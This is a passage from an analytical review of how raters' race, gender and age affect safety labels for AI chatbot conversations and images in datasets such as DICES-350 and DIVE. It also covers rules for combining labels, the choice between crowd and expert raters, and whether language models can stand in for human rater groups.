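Race alone made little clear difference. There was an 89% probability that women were stricter than men, but only a 38% probability that the gap was large. Race and gender together mattered more. White and South Asian women reported more unsafe conversations than men of the same race, while East Asian women reported fewer. Older raters called conversations unsafe less often, and this effect was 94% likely to be large. According to one sentence in the paper, older raters gave fewer "safe" labels, but the coefficient, the plot and the discussion all show fewer "unsafe" ones.

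Homan and colleagues also report that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but their table doesn't support this. The figure comes from the interaction between being East Asian and being a woman, which measures how the gender gap among East Asian raters differs from the gap among White raters. A comparison with White men must also add the separate effects of race and gender. For the first round, this gives −0.135 + 0.242 − 0.766 = −0.659 on the model's scale, so East Asian women were more lenient than White men. For the DICES-350 round, the model adds 0.705 for East Asian raters, which brings the total to 0.046, or almost no difference from White men.

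The model estimates that South Asian raters had a 63% chance of calling a conversation unsafe in that round, up from 11% in the first round, while White raters' chance rose only from 7% to 13%. GRASP has a single Asian category, which probably includes both East Asian and South Asian raters. If its nine Asian women include both very strict South Asian women and much more lenient East Asian women, that would help explain their IRR of 0.073. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspected such subgroups, and splitting the category would test the idea.

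In both analyses, gender alone matters little, combining it with race reveals more, and White men are relatively lenient. Both studies include the 104 DICES-350 raters, so the results do not independently confirm each other. Adding the combined effects also barely improved the multilevel model's predictions.

The multilevel model found a strong effect of age, and GRASP found none. The larger sample and the doubtful age groups in GRASP may contribute to this, but the methods also measure different things. If older raters are a little more lenient about every conversation, their average changes but their pattern of agreement hardly does. In the six-rater example, the two groups objected to different conversations but gave the same number of "unsafe" labels, so a model of average strictness would find no difference between them. A multilevel model can detect this kind of difference if it lets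 a group's effect vary between conversations. The models Homan and colleagues report let the effect of race vary only with the round or with how harmful experts judged a conversation to be.

Multilevel models can also separate the effects of traits that occur together. According to the GRASP paper's counts, 18 of the 25 White raters were in the oldest age group. If those counts are right, age could explain some of White men's preference for "safe". The permutation test as published can't separate the effects of age and race, because it shuffles whole demographic profiles. Shuffling race only among raters in the same age group would help.

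*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) recommends multilevel models over agreement-based methods such as GAI, partly because agreement-based methods need many raters in every group. That is a fair criticism of GRASP on DICES-350, but replacing GAI with a model of average strictness would make it impossible to detect groups that object to different conversations. The paper also found that adding age, gender and ethnicity reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 7.4% in DICES-990, which contains the conversations from the two earlier rounds.

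### The problem of small groups

The only GAI that remains significant after correction is based on nine White men. The permutation test accounts for the group's small size when it calculates significance, because it compares these nine with other groups of nine. But it doesn't give a range of plausible values for the GAI of White men in general, and another nine might have a quite different GAI. The quality checks may also have raised agreement among the remaining men, because 14 of the 19 raters removed were men and frequent disagreement was one of the warning signs.

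Finer groups are smaller still. The GRASP table lists only two White Millennials, who form a single pair, and Prabhakaran and colleagues did not test combinations of race and age because the groups were too small. Multilevel models can produce an estimate for a tiny group by using information from the rest of the data, but the estimate may be very imprecise. Homan and colleagues, who had ten Indigenous raters, estimated that having no more than a high school education made these raters 3.1 times as likely to call content unsafe, compared with White raters. The 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7, which includes both a slight decrease and a very large increase.

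Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, compared GPT-4's safety ratings with those in DICES-350. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating, higher than the median rater's 0.51. But the dataset was again too small to show whether GPT-4 matched some demographic groups better than others, and how closely it matched individual raters varied widely within each group.

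An analyst could use the existing data to recalculate the GAI with each of the nine White men left out in turn. If it fell sharply without one of them, the result would depend on that man. If it stayed about the same each time, the next step would be to recruit more White men and have them label the same 350 conversations.

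## How to use the results to recruit raters and combine labels

GRASP's results can guide which people to recruit as raters. They are also relevant to combining the raters' labels into a single verdict, but the method gives no rule for doing so.

### Choosing whom to recruit

Prabhakaran and colleagues propose recruiting in two stages. In a pilot, a broad mix of people label the same items, and the developer calculates the DSI (the highest GAI on an axis) for each demographic axis. For the main data collection, the developer saves money by diversifying the pool only on the axes that mattered in the pilot. For DICES-350, they recommend diversifying by race and gender together and call age less crucial.

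Raters in a pilot don't all need to label every item. In D3, raters labeled comments in sets of 35, and at least 24 people labeled each set, including three or more from each of eight world regions.

The DSI is a crude guide on its own, because a group can have a high GAI just because its members agree with each other, as Latine women seem to in DICES-350. A developer looking for missing views should check which groups have a normalized XRR clearly below 1 or often vote differently from everyone else. In DICES-350 this check points to White men, so the developer should include them in the rater pool without letting them dominate it.

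A pilot can also only reveal disagreement along the rater traits that it records. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful posts about US elections, found mostly small associations between raters' traits and their labels. The strongest was between political ideology and the label "speculation", at 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The DICES-350 analysis covers raters' race, gender and age but not their political ideology, although 14% of the conversations are about political topics.

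### Whether a pilot transfers to another task

Age has no significant effect in DICES-350, but it does in D3, where about 4,300 people rated how offensive social media comments were. This difference is partly due to the size of the pools. The roughly 2,000 raters aged 18 to 30 in D3 have a GAI of 1.068, which is significant after correction. The 28 millennials in DICES-350 have nearly the same GAI, 1.052, but it is not significant.

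Other age differences in D3 are larger. Raters aged 30 to 50 have a GAI of 0.850. The effect of age depends heavily on region, which a pilot in one country could not have shown. The GAI is 1.402 for Western Europeans aged 18 to 30 and 0.405 for people aged 30 to 50 from the Sinosphere.

The DSI for gender in D3 is 2.172, which comes from raters who chose "other". Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that recruiting non-binary raters should be a priority, but the evidence is thin. Only 41 of the 4,309 raters chose "other". If they were spread at random over the roughly 130 sets of comments, only about five sets would have included at least two of them, the minimum needed to measure agreement. The paper's text also describes the result as significant after correction, while its table marks it as significant only before correction.

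DIVE, the set of AI-generated images, is a closer comparison with DICES-350 because it also covers race, gender and age. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 raters, balanced across 30 combinations of these traits, to judge 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the resulting image. Some groups scored very differently on the two tasks:

| Group | GAI in DICES-350 (conversations) | GAI in DIVE (images) |
|---|---|---|
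| White men | 1.262 | 1.02 |
| White women | 0.752 | 1.14 |
| Latine women | 1.196 | 1.03 |
| Black women | 1.130 | 1.12 |

In DIVE, Black raters from Gen Z (1.39) and Black Millennials (1.30) have the highest GAIs, and both values are significant after correction. Black raters from Gen X have a GAI of only 1.06. The DICES-350 analysis could not have shown this pattern because it did not combine race and age.

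Pandita and colleagues also found that some patterns reversed between two sets of online comments, but chance could explain the reversals. Democratic men had a GAI of 1.152 for offensiveness on YouTube and 0.635 for toxicity on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For men as a whole, the GAI fell from 1.196 to 0.905. None of these four scores is significant, and each comment in the second set had only five raters, so few pairs of Democratic men judged the same comment.

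Race is the trait most often associated with disagreement between raters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined toxicity and hate speech labels and linked polarised ratings to raters' ethnicity in every dataset but one. It is therefore sensible to include race in any pilot, but developers can't predict from this finding which racial group will differ or in what direction.

A pilot on chatbot conversations can justify the choice of raters for more conversations of the same kind, with the same instructions and a similar population. For a different task, it can only provide hypotheses about which raters to choose. Even on the same task, a developer could keep some variety in the demographic traits that seemed unimportant, because without older raters, for example, the developer couldn't detect whether age had started to matter.

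### Rules for combining labels

In the six-rater example, most of group A calls conversation 2 unsafe and most of group B calls conversation 3 unsafe. In each case only two of the six raters object, so a majority vote across the whole pool calls both conversations safe. Several other rules are possible:

| Rule | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 | Conversation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
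| Majority of all raters | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Equal weight per group | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Unsafe if any group's majority says so | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Share of all raters saying "unsafe" | 100% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Share in group A / group B | 100% / 100% | 67% / 0% | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |

Equal weighting averages the groups' shares of "unsafe" labels. It changes nothing here because the groups are the same size, but it can matter in an unbalanced pool. Suppose 35% of 80 raters in one group and 90% of 20 raters in another call a conversation unsafe. A majority vote would label the conversation safe because only 46% of all raters called it unsafe, but equal weighting would label it unsafe because the average of the two groups' shares is 62.5%.

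Weighting the groups equally makes the combined label less precise. Each person in the smaller group counts four times as much as each person in the larger one, and by a standard formula for weighted samples, the 100 raters give only as much precision as 64 raters who all count the same. Equal weighting also assumes that groups should count equally whatever their share of the population, which is a decision about fairness that agreement scores cannot settle.

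If a conversation is flagged whenever a majority of any group calls it unsafe, other groups can't outvote that majority, but with small groups this rule flags far too many conversations. Suppose 30% of people in every group would call a conversation unsafe, so the groups don't differ. A majority vote of 25 raters would flag the conversation about 2% of the time. If those 25 raters were split into five groups of five, at least one group would have an "unsafe" majority about 59% of the time. With 25 raters in each of the five groups, the figure would be about 8%.

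A developer could require four votes out of five instead of three, which would cut the 59% to about 14%. But the stricter rule would miss more real objections. If 60% of a group objected to a conversation, a panel of five would reach four votes only about a third of the time, compared with two-thirds for three votes.

Keeping the full distribution of labels avoids forcing a verdict too early. The records have to include each group's distribution, because conversations 2 and 3 have identical overall shares even though different people object. Estimating these shares also takes many raters. If the true share is 30%, the estimate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points with five raters and still 9 with 25. If a product must either show a reply or block it, someone eventually has to choose a cut-off.

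The best rule for combining labels depends on what happens to flagged items. If a person reviews them, a false alarm takes a few minutes to check, so it is reasonable to flag an item when any group objects. If the labels train a chatbot to refuse requests, the same rule could make it refuse many harmless ones. For training, keeping the distributions of labels seems better, as long as the training method can use them.

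GRASP can help narrow down which groups need a separate vote. The developer should choose these groups from pilot data, before seeing the new labels, because every extra group adds another chance of a false alarm. Voting agreement is more useful than GAI for choosing them.

### How much the pool changes the verdict

Rastogi and colleagues simulated the small panels that developers often use. For each image, they drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's ratings, and repeated this 100 times. They counted the images that one panel flagged and the other passed in at least half of the repetitions.

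Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that the remaining raters passed. White raters passed 17 that the other raters flagged. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed.

Random differences between panels can't explain these counts. If both panels came from the same set of ratings, the first would flag an image and the second pass it at most 25% of the time, well short of half. But each image had only about 32 ratings, or roughly six from each ethnic group, so the simulation drew almost the same five people every time. Six other Black raters might have judged the image differently. Rerunning the simulation with shuffled ethnicities would show how many such images to expect by chance.

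The researchers also chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about, so the share of affected items would probably be lower in ordinary use.

### Crowd and expert labels

The choice between crowd and expert labels can matter more than the crowd's demographic mix. In DICES-350, one safety expert labelled each conversation and a panel of five verified the label. Aroyo and colleagues report that the crowd's majority label differed from the expert label in 34% of conversations, or about 119. In 30% of conversations the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. The voting agreement between White raters and all other raters suggests that those two groups would disagree on roughly 59 conversations.

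These experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have spotted policy violations that the crowd missed. The crowd may also have found the policy too strict, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Experts are sometimes less strict than diverse raters. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the DIVE images, found that for 25% of images the experts' majority said "safe" but the diverse raters found the image unsafe. The gap was largest for bias. The 25% figure is inflated because the researchers gave priority to images that the original submitter had called unsafe but only one or two of five trained raters had flagged, so most of the trained raters had already judged them safe.

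*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* distinguishes expert raters, who are trained to apply a prescribed standard, from crowd raters, who report their own perceptions. A developer can keep both sets of labels and investigate where they conflict.

The same paper proposes choosing raters within each group by how well their scores track the severity of violations, as judged by either the trained raters or the rest of the crowd. This could remove inattentive raters, but choosing people who match the trained raters would favour those who agree with the policy. The resulting pool could be diverse in race and gender but miss the disagreement it was recruited to capture.

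### The objection to demographic grouping

Someone's race, age or gender is a poor guide to how that person will label a particular item. Inferring an individual's view from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. For *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues trained models to predict the toxicity labels of 5,002 individual raters. The basic model had a separate component for each rater. A second version added components for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third assigned raters to groups at random.

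The real groups gave no significant improvement over the basic model or the random groups. For example, the accuracy scores for women were 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. But the basic model had already learned from each rater's own labels, which a developer doesn't have when deciding whom to recruit. The study also tested only one trait at a time.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) addressed both limits. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five tasks, including DICES-350, and described each rater by age, gender, race and education together. These traits improved predictions for raters whose other labels were in the training data, but an ID number for each rater helped much more. For new raters, the traits added almost nothing. The gains came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, so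 the model seems to have used the combination to identify individual raters.

*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) found a more favourable result on DICES-350. For new raters judging new conversations, traits raised the score from 0.340 to 0.400, where 1 is perfect. Replacing traits with an ID and a few labels from each new rater raised it to 0.434. When the model had already seen other people's labels for the same conversations, as it had in the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, traits raised the score only from 0.440 to 0.453, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

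The objection therefore holds for individuals, but a trait that predicts individual labels poorly can still change the result of a majority vote. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would call a conversation unsafe. Guessing each person's label from their group would be right only 60% of the time. A majority of a 25-person panel would say "unsafe" about 85% of the time if the panel came from the first group, and about 15% of the time if it came from the second.

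Aroyo and colleagues give a different reason for grouping raters by demographics, which they use as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. This is a fair reason to start with demographics, but if political views or experience of harassment explain the labels better than race does, a developer should ask raters about those instead and recruit accordingly.

A group difference also doesn't show that the group's view deserves extra weight. GRASP cannot separate valuable disagreement from error, as Prabhakaran and colleagues admit, and a misunderstanding common in one group would raise its GAI just as a shared value would. Oesterling and colleagues found DICES-350 raters who misread the task, but also some who objected to the chatbot asking follow-up questions, especially about controversial topics. Those objections may reflect a real difference of opinion.

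Asking raters for reasons helps tell these apart. In the 2024 report on DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues used a language model to summarise comments from three groups of women with significant GAIs. The summaries for Black and East Asian women showed no notable differences in reasoning from other groups. These women may have shared the pool's concerns but applied them more consistently, though only 8.4% of ratings came with a comment.

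### Language models as stand-ins for rater groups

Recruiting enough people from every group is expensive, so developers may want to have a language model answer as a member of each group instead. Rastogi and colleagues tried this on DIVE with a small Gemma model. Without demographic information in the prompt, the model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.024 with people's. When the prompt named a group, the correlation rose to 0.23. But it rose by a similar amount for every group, so the longer prompt may just have made the model better at the task. Giving the model the wrong group's traits would test this.

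In *PERSEVAL*, changing a trait in the prompt rarely changed the models' labels on DICES-350. Five examples of a person's own labels helped Llama 3.1 8B much more than a description of that person did.

Larger models are better at predicting how groups of people will answer questions, at least on surveys. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on this task. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular and 100 is perfect. Models had particular trouble with specific demographic groups, and the usual training to follow instructions made predictions worse on questions that divided people. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

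Two papers from 2026 suggest that uneven representation remains a problem. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content moderation judgements with those of human raters. For models profiled on three other datasets, their judgements were consistently furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. In D3, people aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa have a GAI of 1.365, which is significant after correction. Models may therefore be a poor substitute for raters from the kind of group that GRASP identifies.

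*AltRA-Test* replaces one human label in a small panel with a model's label and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. With each model's best prompt, 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed. But a model does well on the test by matching what raters have in common, so it can pass even if its labels don't reflect the views of a dissenting group. *AltRA-Test* therefore also proposes running the test within each group. It recommends the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. The GRASP figures imply agreement of about 0.17 for the DICES-350 pool, so results on that dataset need caution.

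A developer who wants to use a model in place of a group of raters should first collect labels from real members of that group and compare the model's labels with theirs. The developer should look closely at items where the group disagrees with the other raters, because a model that matches the group only where everyone agrees adds nothing to the other raters' labels.
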